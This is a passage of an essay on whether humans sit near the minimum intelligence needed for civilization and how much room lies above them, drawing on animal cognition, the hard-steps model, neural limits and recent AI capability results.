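| Bottlenose dolphin | Uncertain | 6 to 13 billion | No hands, no fire, no land |
| Raven | 2.2 billion | 1.2 billion | Beak and feet for tools; flight limits brain weight |
| Octopus | 0.5 billion | No cortex | Short, mostly solitary life; no fire |

Elephants have three times as many neurons as humans, but about 98% of them are in the cerebellum, perhaps partly to control the trunk. The count comes from a single animal. In the cortex, elephants have about a third as many neurons as humans. They live for 60 years or more in close families, so short lives or isolation probably don't explain why they haven't built a civilization. A lack of intelligence is a reasonable explanation, though their bodies and diet may also have held them back.

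Dolphins are much harder to judge. They copy each other's sounds, and some learn from their mothers to protect their snouts with sponges while they search the sea floor for food. But no animal can light a fire or smelt metal under water. A 2014 study estimated that the long-finned pilot whale, a relative of theirs, has 37 billion neurons in its cortex, more than twice as many as we do. Some neuroscientists think the study's method overcounts. If the figure is right, either neuron counts are a bad measure of intelligence or a very intelligent animal can live in the sea for millions of years without building anything.

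New Caledonian crows cut tools from leaves to fish grubs out of logs. Bridges and colleagues mention that the three known tool designs seem to have developed from a single original, which would be a small case of accumulating culture. The crows' brains are tiny, so they may well lack the intelligence for civilization, but they would also struggle to dig a field or carry a log.

About two thirds of an octopus's neurons are in its arms, which can handle objects very well. Most species live for only a year or two and die after breeding, so parents can't teach their young. In 1977, Jerome Wodinsky removed a pair of glands from female octopuses that had laid eggs, and the females started eating again and lived for months longer. Their early death therefore has a fairly simple cause that evolution could perhaps change. Some researchers think human brains grew because people needed to outwit each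 other, and a commenter on Stuart Armstrong's essay *The Octopus, the Dolphin and Us* adds that solitary animals such as octopuses may never have that need.

*The Cosmic Zoo* suggests that technology may require several traits, including neural complexity, dexterity, social complexity, long life and survival beyond the age of reproduction. Each is fairly common, but few species combine them all. If so, humans might have been the first species to have them all, with intelligence as only one of the traits required.

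### How much of the gap is language

*How Smart Are Humans?* proposes that humans may owe most of their lead over other animals to language. In the comments, its author suggests that orangutans with language might eventually outcompete humans without it. If so, the fact that humans have been to space and orangutans haven't is poor evidence of how much their intelligence differs.

Studying people who grew up without language could in principle test this, but the known cases are too unusual to settle it. Genie, an American girl, was kept in isolation by her father until she was 13. A year later, her estimated mental age was between five and eight. She had also suffered severe abuse and had almost nothing to see or do, so nobody can say how much of the damage came from the lack of language.

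Apes who have learned some language provide better evidence. In one study, Kanzi responded correctly to 72% of 660 spoken requests, compared with 66% for a two-year-old girl. The girl went on to speak in full sentences, but Kanzi never got far beyond short combinations of symbols. Apes can learn words without learning the rest of language, probably because their brains can't support it. One commenter on the post similarly argues that communication takes place in the brain and is therefore part of intelligence. If intelligence is defined that broadly, the language explanation is a claim about which part of our intelligence mattered most.

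The main reply on the forum extends Bostrom's argument to language, which would make human language a poor, early version too. Language is a slow way to share knowledge. Training a student to an expert's level takes years, and in a 2019 comparison of 17 languages, speech conveyed only about 39 bits, or roughly five typed characters, per second.

But slowness doesn't show that our language is close to the minimum needed for civilization. The reply holds only if takeoff came soon after language, but people probably had the capacity for language more than 100,000 years before anyone farmed. Language could have improved a lot in that time, or it could have been more than good enough from the start.

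### The start-up problem

Large brains use a lot of energy. *Smart Enough to Go Extinct?* gives the usual figures for humans, whose brains make up about 2% of body weight and use about 20% of the body's energy at rest. If much of the benefit of a large brain comes from learning what others know, that benefit justifies the energy only where there is already something worth learning. Yet a species needs large brains to produce a culture worth learning. Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson used a similar problem in 1996 to explain why many animals have culture but very few build on it.

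A simple calculation shows how this can trap a species. Suppose that a skill gives its owner b more surviving offspring, that the extra brain needed to copy it costs c, and that q is the chance of growing up near somebody who has the skill. Better copyists spread only if

q × b > c

If b is 20% and c is 2%, q must be above 10%. If only one animal in a thousand invents the skill unaided, and each youngster watches 20 others, q is about 2%. The brain's expected benefit is then a fifth of c, so selection removes it. If everyone already has the skill, the expected benefit is ten times c. Van Leeuwen and colleagues' chimpanzees were in a position similar to the first case. Some could learn to work the machine, but they had nobody to learn from until the researchers trained a demonstrator.

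A species might escape if its brain grew for some other reason, such as managing rivals and allies, or if a richer diet made a larger brain easier to fuel. Easy skills could also help, because many individuals invent them, and a brain that evolved to copy them could later copy harder ones. Once q × b exceeded c, culture and brains would each make the other more valuable, and intelligence could rise quickly. In the hazard model, a faster rise means a larger overshoot.

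The problem would also explain why clever animals often stay at the same level of intelligence for a very long time. Some ancestors of today's dolphins already had unusually large brains 15 million years ago. The argument for Bostrom's claim starts from a slow rise in intelligence, which happened in our lineage but does not usually happen in clever animals.

In *Intrinsic negative feedback as a limiting factor*, a review in *F1000Research*, Arold (2021) proposes another reason for these long pauses. Arold argues that the physical obstacles to human-like intelligence are too minor to explain why it evolved only once. For example, changing the activity of a single gene in mice produced a primate-like increase in the cells that make neurons. Other species could also feed a larger brain, for instance by eating richer food or foraging together.

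Arold therefore suggests that high intelligence usually harms the animals that have it. Capuchin monkeys, which are clever and quarrelsome, are most often killed by other capuchins. Macaques on Thai islands open shellfish with stones so efficiently that they are depleting their supply. Early humans may have escaped this kind of harm because only about 10 people lived in every 100 square kilometres.

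Arold presents this as speculation, and the examples are weak. Macaques that run out of shellfish lose a food source, but that doesn't make less intelligent macaques more successful. Arold also accepts that the necessary traits may have to evolve together, and that nobody can yet estimate how unlikely the combination is. An unlikely combination would explain why we are alone, even if intelligence has no hidden disadvantage.

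### A sample of one

Only an intelligent species can ask how easily intelligence evolves, so our own existence is weak evidence about the answer. Chimpanzees are weak evidence too, because an intelligent species will usually have intelligent relatives. Armstrong therefore looks at animals more distantly related to us, such as dolphins and octopuses. Our last common ancestor with dolphins was a small mammal that lived among the dinosaurs, and the one we share with octopuses was probably less than a centimetre long, with a very simple brain.

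If that tiny animal's descendants could evolve into octopuses, and if the small mammal was no cleverer than an octopus, then evolution can get from almost no brain to a dolphin's fairly easily. This argument assumes that intelligence is roughly a single scale, and the shared ancestors may have passed on something rare that made large brains possible. It also goes only as far as dolphins, so it can't settle whether getting from there to human intelligence is easy. Dornhaus argues in *Aliens Are Likely to Be Smart But Not "Intelligent"* that evolution on other planets may well produce good problem-solvers but is less likely to produce minds like ours.

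The fact that only humans have built a civilization is even weaker evidence than it seems about how hard civilization is to evolve. If a species on Earth started building one every 10 million years on average, the chance that a second would start within 12,000 years of the first would be only about 0.1%. Humans have also taken much of the best land since then, and wild mammals now make up only about 4% of the total weight of mammals. The first species to build a civilization can prevent others from doing so long before they are ready, so we should expect to be alone whether civilization is fairly easy or extremely hard to evolve.

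The time before takeoff is more informative. The first civilization on any planet has no predecessors, but if takeoff is easy for clever animals, it should happen soon after they appear. If dolphins and other large-brained animals of 15 million years ago could have built a civilization, a rate of one takeoff per million years would almost certainly have produced one long before ours, while a rate of one per 10 million years would leave a 22% chance of none.

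### The hard-steps model

In 1983, the physicist Brandon Carter argued from timing that intelligent life is very rare. Humans appeared about halfway through the Sun's life of roughly 10 billion years. Carter saw no reason why the time intelligence takes to evolve should be close to the lifetime of a star. If intelligence usually evolved much faster than stars age, we should have appeared much earlier. He concluded that it usually takes far longer to evolve than a star lasts, and that observers exist only on the few planets where it evolved in time.

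In this model, a hard step is one that intelligent life requires but that would usually take longer than the time available. With n hard steps, the chance of completing them all by time t is proportional to tⁿ. Planets that complete them all do so, on average, n/(n + 1) of the way through the available time. Carter proposed one or two steps, possibly including the last growth of the human brain. By more recent estimates, life on Earth has another 1 to 1.9 billion years. That puts us 70 to 80% of the way through, which fits two to four steps better.

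Hard steps should also be spread fairly evenly over time, as in Yudkowsky's lockpicker example. *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life*, by Daniel Mills and colleagues, lists five popular candidates: the origin of life, photosynthesis that releases oxygen, complex cells, animals, and *Homo sapiens*. The gaps between them average 0.84 billion years, which looks like good evidence for the model.

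The last gap is less convincing if Armstrong is right that evolution reaches a dolphin's intelligence easily. Toothed whales' brains first became unusually large about 35 million years ago. If the hard step was only from dolphin intelligence to ours, it took at most 35 million years. With three or four hard steps spread at random over some 5 billion years, the chance that a particular one would be that quick is only 2 or 3%. So the step to human intelligence was probably not hard in Carter's sense, though it could still have been unlikely to happen within a few million years.

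Mills and colleagues doubt that there were any hard steps. A trait that seems to have evolved only once may have evolved several times and died out in every lineage but one, or the first lineage to have it may have kept others from evolving it. The planet itself could have caused the delay. People need at least 53 to 59% of today's oxygen level to live somewhere permanently, and open fires need about 88%. The air has reliably contained that much for only about 400 million years, the last 9% of Earth's history.

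A lack of oxygen explains why no species built a civilization a billion years ago, but not why none did for most of the last 400 million years, when a clever enough land animal could have made fire. Mills and colleagues mention other slow changes, such as those in climate and nutrients, but they don't claim to have disproved the hard-steps model.

If Carter was right about the brain, evolution normally stops at animals like chimpanzees and dolphins, and minds like ours are extremely rare. That rarity wouldn't mean that human intelligence is high, since a species could get past an improbable step and still be only just able to build a civilization. If Mills and colleagues are right, other animals would probably have reached our level eventually and we were first, which is closer to Bostrom's view of humans as the species that happened to fill the niche. But even then, humans could be well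 above the minimum intelligence needed, because a civilization that is likely to appear over hundreds of millions of years can still take a long time to arrive once a species is clever enough.

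## Whether being near the minimum means there is much room above

Bostrom's claim doesn't by itself show that intelligence could rise far above the human level, although people mostly use it to argue for such headroom. The minimum intelligence needed to build a civilization doesn't determine the maximum that brains or machines can reach. If the range between the two is narrow, humans could be only just able to build a civilization and also be close to the highest intelligence possible. They could also be well above the minimum and still have enormous room above them.

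The timing of civilization provides some evidence about how much room there is above the minimum. A lineage that started a civilization while its intelligence was still rising had probably not reached its upper limit, but one whose intelligence had stopped rising long before the climate allowed civilization might have. The evidence from our lineage is mixed, because human brains grew until near the end of the ice age and then seem to have shrunk.

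Another argument is that a ceiling just above us would be a coincidence, but this convinces only people who already think the range of possible ceilings is wide. On the crude scale of brain volume, humans are about 8 standard deviations above chimpanzees. Suppose the ceiling is equally likely to be anywhere between us and 20 standard deviations above chimpanzees. The chance that it is within one standard deviation of us is then one in 12. If the ceiling could be at most 10 standard deviations above chimpanzees, that chance would be one half.

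### Three different ceilings

How much headroom there is depends on what is allowed to change.

- **Natural selection in an ape.** Each small change has to help its carriers leave more children, in a body that walks upright, gives birth and finds its own food.
- **Any biology.** Brains would still consist of living cells, but engineers could choose the genes, the diet and even the shape of the body.
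- **Physics.** A mind could run on any material, and only the laws of nature would limit it.

The first ceiling is at least as high as the intelligence of the cleverest people who have ever lived. Yudkowsky gives the example of John von Neumann, a twentieth-century mathematician who intimidated other great scientists and whose brain was apparently less than twice the average size. On a bell curve, the top person in a billion scores about six standard deviations above the average, so an ape's brain can reach at least that level.

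A simple calculation suggests that the second ceiling is higher. If 1,000 gene variants each raised intelligence by the same small amount, and each made up half of the copies of its gene in the population, someone with two copies of every variant would be √(2 × 1,000), or about 45, standard deviations above the average, counting only the variation that these genes cause. That number isn't realistic, because effects measured in ordinary people would surely stop adding up long before that point. But someone even a small fraction of that distance above the average would be more intelligent than anyone who has ever lived.

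### Yudkowsky's argument from human evolution

Yudkowsky's case for headroom in his 2013 report has three main steps.

1. Evolution showed no sign of slowing returns on the way to humans.
2. Brains grew as they became more efficient, so more thinking must still have been worth its cost.
3. A species as young as ours is unlikely to have crossed every important threshold already.

#### Returns did not slow down

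If each gain in intelligence were much harder than the one before, progress should have slowed as our ancestors approached the human level. By Yudkowsky's rough dates, *Australopithecus* took 3.2 million years to evolve into *Homo erectus*, which took only 1.8 million years to evolve into us. He admits that these species are arbitrary markers, but he also relies on brain size, tools and campfires, which he thinks show steady or slightly accelerating progress.

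However, selection for intelligence probably strengthened over time, so steady progress could hide falling returns. Yudkowsky replies that a variant with a small advantage usually disappears by chance, so evolution would have almost stopped if each new mutation had helped much less than earlier ones. He allows for an exception when people strongly prefer clever mates, because a slight increase in intelligence could then bring many more children even if it had little other use.

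He also argues that if returns had fallen, other species should have nearly caught up with us. Many species are poisonous, for example, and none has taken over the world by having the best poison. Neanderthals complicate this argument because they may have been nearly as intelligent as we are and died out for other reasons. The lack of close rivals today is therefore weak evidence that returns stayed high.

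Even if returns stayed high all the way to humans, they could fall immediately afterwards. Yudkowsky answers that nobody has given a reason why the difficulty should rise sharply at exactly that point. That makes a sudden ceiling less likely but doesn't rule one out.

#### Brains grew as they became more efficient

Yudkowsky's second step uses the Jevons paradox from economics. When lighting becomes more efficient, people may use so much more of it that they spend more on lighting. Suppose a mutation similarly makes a brain more efficient, so that it can do the same work with 19% of the body's energy instead of 20%. If extra thinking is worth little, selection should favour a smaller brain that saves the difference, but in our lineage brains grew.

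A simple model shows how much this rules out. Let the value of a little more thinking be w^(−σ), where w is the amount of thinking the brain already does and σ measures how fast the value falls. Let e be the thinking done per unit of energy and c the cost of energy to the animal. Selection should increase the brain's energy use, x, until the last unit only just repays its cost, which gives

x = (e^(1−σ) / c)^(1/σ)

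| How fast the value of extra thinking falls | Change in the brain's energy use if efficiency doubles |
|---|---|
| Slowly (σ = ½) | Doubles |
| In proportion to the thinking already done (σ = 1) | None |
| Quickly (σ = 2) | Falls by 29% |

Growing brains are therefore evidence against a very rapid fall in the value of thinking, but they are compatible with diminishing returns like those in the first row, where four times as much thinking brings only twice the benefit.

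Other changes could also have made brains grow. If food became easier to get, c would fall, and larger brains could be worth the energy they use even with quickly falling returns. This probably can't explain everything, because with σ = 2, energy would have had to become nine times easier to get for the brain to triple its energy use. Competition is a more serious alternative. If people needed intelligence mainly to outwit each other, they would have had to keep getting cleverer to keep up, and that growth would be little evidence of how useful more intelligence would be for science.

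Yudkowsky himself cautions that our brains are probably not at a strict size limit, since some people have unusually large heads without their mothers dying in childbirth, and Neanderthals may have had larger brains than ours. He infers that there can't have been strong selection for larger brains in recent evolutionary history, or they would have grown to reach the limit. In a footnote, he suggests that later gains in efficiency may have made brains smaller instead. People would not necessarily have become less intelligent, but either extra thinking or extra brain tissue would have become less valuable.

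The apparent shrinkage of human brains since the ice age fits this suggestion, and it weakens the second step at the human level, where any headroom would begin. But the shrinkage suggests only that extra brain tissue stopped helping people leave more descendants. Selection can stop favouring intelligence long before extra intelligence stops being useful for mathematics. Von Neumann, for example, was an exceptional mathematician but had only one child.

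#### Thresholds still to cross

The third step is a response to the objection that much of the human lead over chimpanzees may come from one-time gains, such as becoming able to pass on knowledge through language. If so, further improvements to the brain might never bring another gain as large as the one that separated us from other apes.

Yudkowsky accepts that our ancestors crossed such thresholds but doubts that "such a young species as ours" is already 99% of the way past them. People can't copy a skill directly from one brain to another, for instance, or make a thousand copies of their best scientist. He also questions whether humans can understand anything understandable, pointing out that many people try and fail to learn linear algebra. With endless time and paper, they could carry out by hand every step of a computer program that understood it, without understanding it themselves.

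Crossing a threshold completely might bring little more benefit than crossing it partly. In Yudkowsky's example, going from sharing no knowledge to sharing 1% of it could matter more to a population than going from 1% to 99%. But he also notes that printing came long after speech and writing, and growth seems to have been greater after printing than after either of them.

This is the step that depends most on Bostrom's claim, because "young" has to mean that we have only just become able to do what we do. If people had modern language more than 100,000 years before anyone farmed, they may have crossed the communication threshold long ago. Yudkowsky's examples of what humans still can't do are better evidence than our age. They show that improvements are conceivable, though not how much each would add. He concedes that all the technologies we can imagine seem to be within human understanding,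 but anything beyond it would be hard for us to imagine.

### Why natural selection might leave easy gains unused

If more intelligence is possible and useful, it is odd that we haven't already evolved it. *The Wisdom of Nature* (Bostrom and Sandberg, 2008) proposes testing any suggested improvement to humans by asking why evolution hasn't already produced it, and gives three kinds of answer that would make the improvement believable.

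Some of the constraints on our ancestors' brains have since weakened. A larger or busier brain uses more food, which was often scarce for our ancestors but is now plentiful in rich countries. The brain uses about 60% of a newborn's energy, so the demand is greatest when a child is most vulnerable. Babies' heads also had to fit through the birth canal, but surgeons can now deliver babies by caesarean section. A longer childhood would give the brain more time to grow after birth, and a long childhood is much less dangerous than it used to be.

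Selection favours traits that lead to more descendants, whereas people may value mathematics for its own sake. Bostrom, Sandberg and van der Merwe (2021), in *The Evolutionary Optimality Challenge*, add that there has been little specific selection for reading or arithmetic. Fairly small changes to the brain might therefore improve both a great deal. Those changes might also weaken the sense of smell or the ability to notice movement at the edge of vision, but most office workers need these abilities less than hunters do.

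Evolution can't reach some designs, such as high-performance silicon chips, which living cells can't make. It can also get stuck when every small change makes things worse, even though a large one would help. The appendix may be an example, since removing it prevents appendicitis but a slightly smaller one is more likely to become infected. Other improvements haven't had time to spread, since a variant with a 0.1% advantage can take more than 200,000 years to become common.

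Lack of time fits Bostrom's claim best. If civilization began while selection was still raising intelligence, useful variants should still have been spreading then. The other answers work equally well if humans are far above the minimum, because food is plentiful and cells can't make silicon chips in either case.

The test also gives reasons for caution, because Bostrom and Sandberg advise suspecting a hidden drawback when nobody can explain why a change that looks useful hasn't evolved. One gene variant raises the risk of Alzheimer's disease but reduces diarrhoea in childhood and may protect the developing brain. Variants that raise intelligence could also have harmful side effects, which might be why many of them remain uncommon.

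### Limits on brains made of cells

Douglas Fox argued for a low ceiling on intelligence in *The Limits of Intelligence*, a 2011 article in Scientific American. The obvious way to improve a brain is to enlarge it, but a larger brain needs longer connections, so signals take longer to cross it. Thicker axons, the fibres that connect neurons, carry signals faster, but doubling an axon's width doubles its energy use and raises signal speed by only about 40%.

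These figures imply that a larger brain would need much more energy to keep its signals as quick. If a brain doubles in volume and keeps its shape, its axons have to be about 26% longer, and about 59% thicker for signals to arrive as quickly as before. Each long axon then uses twice as much energy, so twice as many of them use four times as much. Communication already accounts for 80% of the energy the human cortex uses. Real brains save energy by having some signal delay and relatively few long-distance connections. But those connections seem to matter for intelligence, since two studies in 2009 found that people with more direct links between brain areas did better on tests of IQ or working memory.

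Smaller neurons would shorten the distances between them. Primates have benefited from this, because their neurons grow very little as their brains get larger. According to Fox, a rodent with as many neurons as a human would need a brain weighing 45 kilograms. But neurons can't shrink indefinitely. They produce signals by opening tiny valves called ion channels, which heat can open by accident. A thin axon has few channels, so one opening by accident can set off a false signal. The neuroscientist Simon Laughlin and his colleagues calculated that axons become too noisy to work at about 150 to 200 nanometres across. The brain's smallest axons probably already send about six false signals a second, and slightly thinner ones would send more than 100.

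The neurobiologist Gerhard Roth adds that honeybees, octopuses, crows and mammals have the same basic circuits for tasks such as vision and memory. Such different animals may have arrived at similar designs because there is little left to improve, or because each lineage got stuck at the same point. The human advantage may depend more on how those circuits connect than on the circuits themselves.

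Laughlin doubts that there is a fixed maximum and expects diminishing returns. The limits Fox describes apply mainly to making brains larger or packing neurons more tightly. People with brains of the same size differ greatly in ability, so better organization could raise intelligence without either change.

#### Miles's argument that selection stops at language

James Miles, in *We're as Smart as the Universe Gets*, argues that social conditions, rather than the brain's wiring, limit how intelligent a species can become. He thinks intelligence normally stays low because clever animals are better at cheating each other, which keeps their groups small. In his account, humans escaped this limit when their brains became complex enough for language and shared ideas, which allowed huge numbers of strangers to cooperate. From then on, Miles says, culture rather than biology held groups together,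 and selection could no longer raise intelligence. He concludes that no species anywhere can naturally evolve to be more intelligent than we are, and that aliens would have an average IQ of about 100.

But natural selection still operates in large groups. If cleverer people leave more or fewer surviving children, average intelligence can change. The ancient DNA from Europe and the Middle East shows selection on many genes, and changes in the genetic scores linked to schooling and test results, long after people had language.

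Miles's conclusion also requires every species to develop language and large societies at the same level of intelligence. A species that evolves quickly or has to wait for better conditions could be well past that level before selection stops. If he were right that evolution stops almost immediately, that would support Bostrom's claim, because every civilization would begin near the minimum and stay there. His ceiling applies only to minds that evolve naturally, and he discusses AI separately.

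#### Which limits apply to what

| Limit | Apes evolving naturally | Engineered brains made of cells | Machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birth canal | Yes | No | No |
| Scarce food | Yes | Much less | No, though they need electricity |
| Every step must help leave more descendants | Yes | No | No |
| Slow axons | Yes | Yes | No |
| Noisy ion channels | Yes | Yes | No |
| Speed of light and waste heat | Yes | Yes | Yes |

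Signals travel at roughly 100 metres a second in the fastest axons and about two million times faster in optical fibre. Computer chips also have noise problems. Fox wrote that once transistors shrink to about 10 nanometres, a single misplaced atom can make them unreliable. But engineers can start again with a different design, whereas evolution has to modify parts that have existed for half a billion years.

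Yudkowsky gives the freely rotating wheel as another example of this difference. Evolution has produced it only a few times, mostly at the scale of molecules, because a partly formed wheel is useless. An engineer can plan the whole wheel in advance.

### What AI has shown

AI provides direct evidence about minds that don't depend on cells. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that had been open since 1859. He said he discovered it "working with Claude", the company's AI model (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Mathematician Claims He and Claude Found a Riemann Proof*, 2026). The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it the next day, after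 dozens of people had compiled the code and several independent programs had checked the proof.

This was a joint achievement, so it doesn't directly compare Claude with a mathematician working alone. A more direct comparison comes from METR, an organization that tests AI models. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found that models usually match or beat skilled people on METR's coding tasks. Human performance is therefore not the upper limit in fields like these, where a computer can check the answer.

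The results also bear on Yudkowsky's argument that nothing should make progress suddenly harder at the human level. In programming, AI reached that level and kept improving. Progress has been more uneven in other areas. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff judged none of them useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These weaknesses may last, or the tasks may just be harder to train for, since training works best when a computer can check whether an answer is right.

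Beating people at a task shows that better performance is possible, but none of this evidence shows how far intelligence could exceed ours. Machines can also do well by working faster or running many copies at once, and Yudkowsky does not count a sped-up human mind as a superintelligence. Still, speed and copying are real advantages, and biological brains can't easily gain either.

AI is also not evidence of how intelligent the first farmers had to be. The models learned from an enormous amount of human writing, so they started with accumulated knowledge that people before civilization lacked. But they make Bostrom's claim less important to the case for headroom. In 2014, the claim was one of the few reasons to think that minds could exceed ours in anything as broad as mathematics or programming. Now there are working examples, and they would be equally strong evidence if humans were far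 above the minimum.

### Whether one scale can hold every mind

Saying there is "room above us" assumes that intelligence is a single scale with humans at one point on it. Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) reject that assumption in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*. They define intelligence as the ability to use information to achieve goals in different environments. There are countless possible goals and environments, and no neutral way to decide how much each should count, so two equally reasonable scoring systems might give the same mind very different scores.

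They expect AI to combine abilities far beyond ours with mistakes that few people would make. Neither a bizarre mistake nor an excellent IQ score would prove how well such a system could do other tasks. METR's results fit this description, since models are better than most skilled people at programming but worse at judging philosophical arguments.

This weakens the conclusion that there is much room above us more than it weakens the claim about the minimum, which needs only a rough ordering of our ancestors. An ordering that works for *Australopithecus*, *Homo erectus* and us may not extend to an octopus or a computer program.

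Judging how much room there is above humans also requires a way to measure distances in intelligence. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, points out that nobody has a scale for AI on which one extra unit always means the same improvement, as one degree Celsius always means the same increase in temperature. Test scores can show that one system is better than another, but not how much better. Standard deviations have the same problem when applied to other species or machines, because they describe differences between living people.

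Some minds can be compared without a single scale. If one mind does at least as well as another at every task and better at some, it is more capable however much each task counts. A machine might surpass people in this way, but Chilson and Schwitzgebel think a mixture of strengths and weaknesses is much more likely. The room above us would then have to be measured one ability at a time, and there could be a great deal of it in mathematics and very little in something else.
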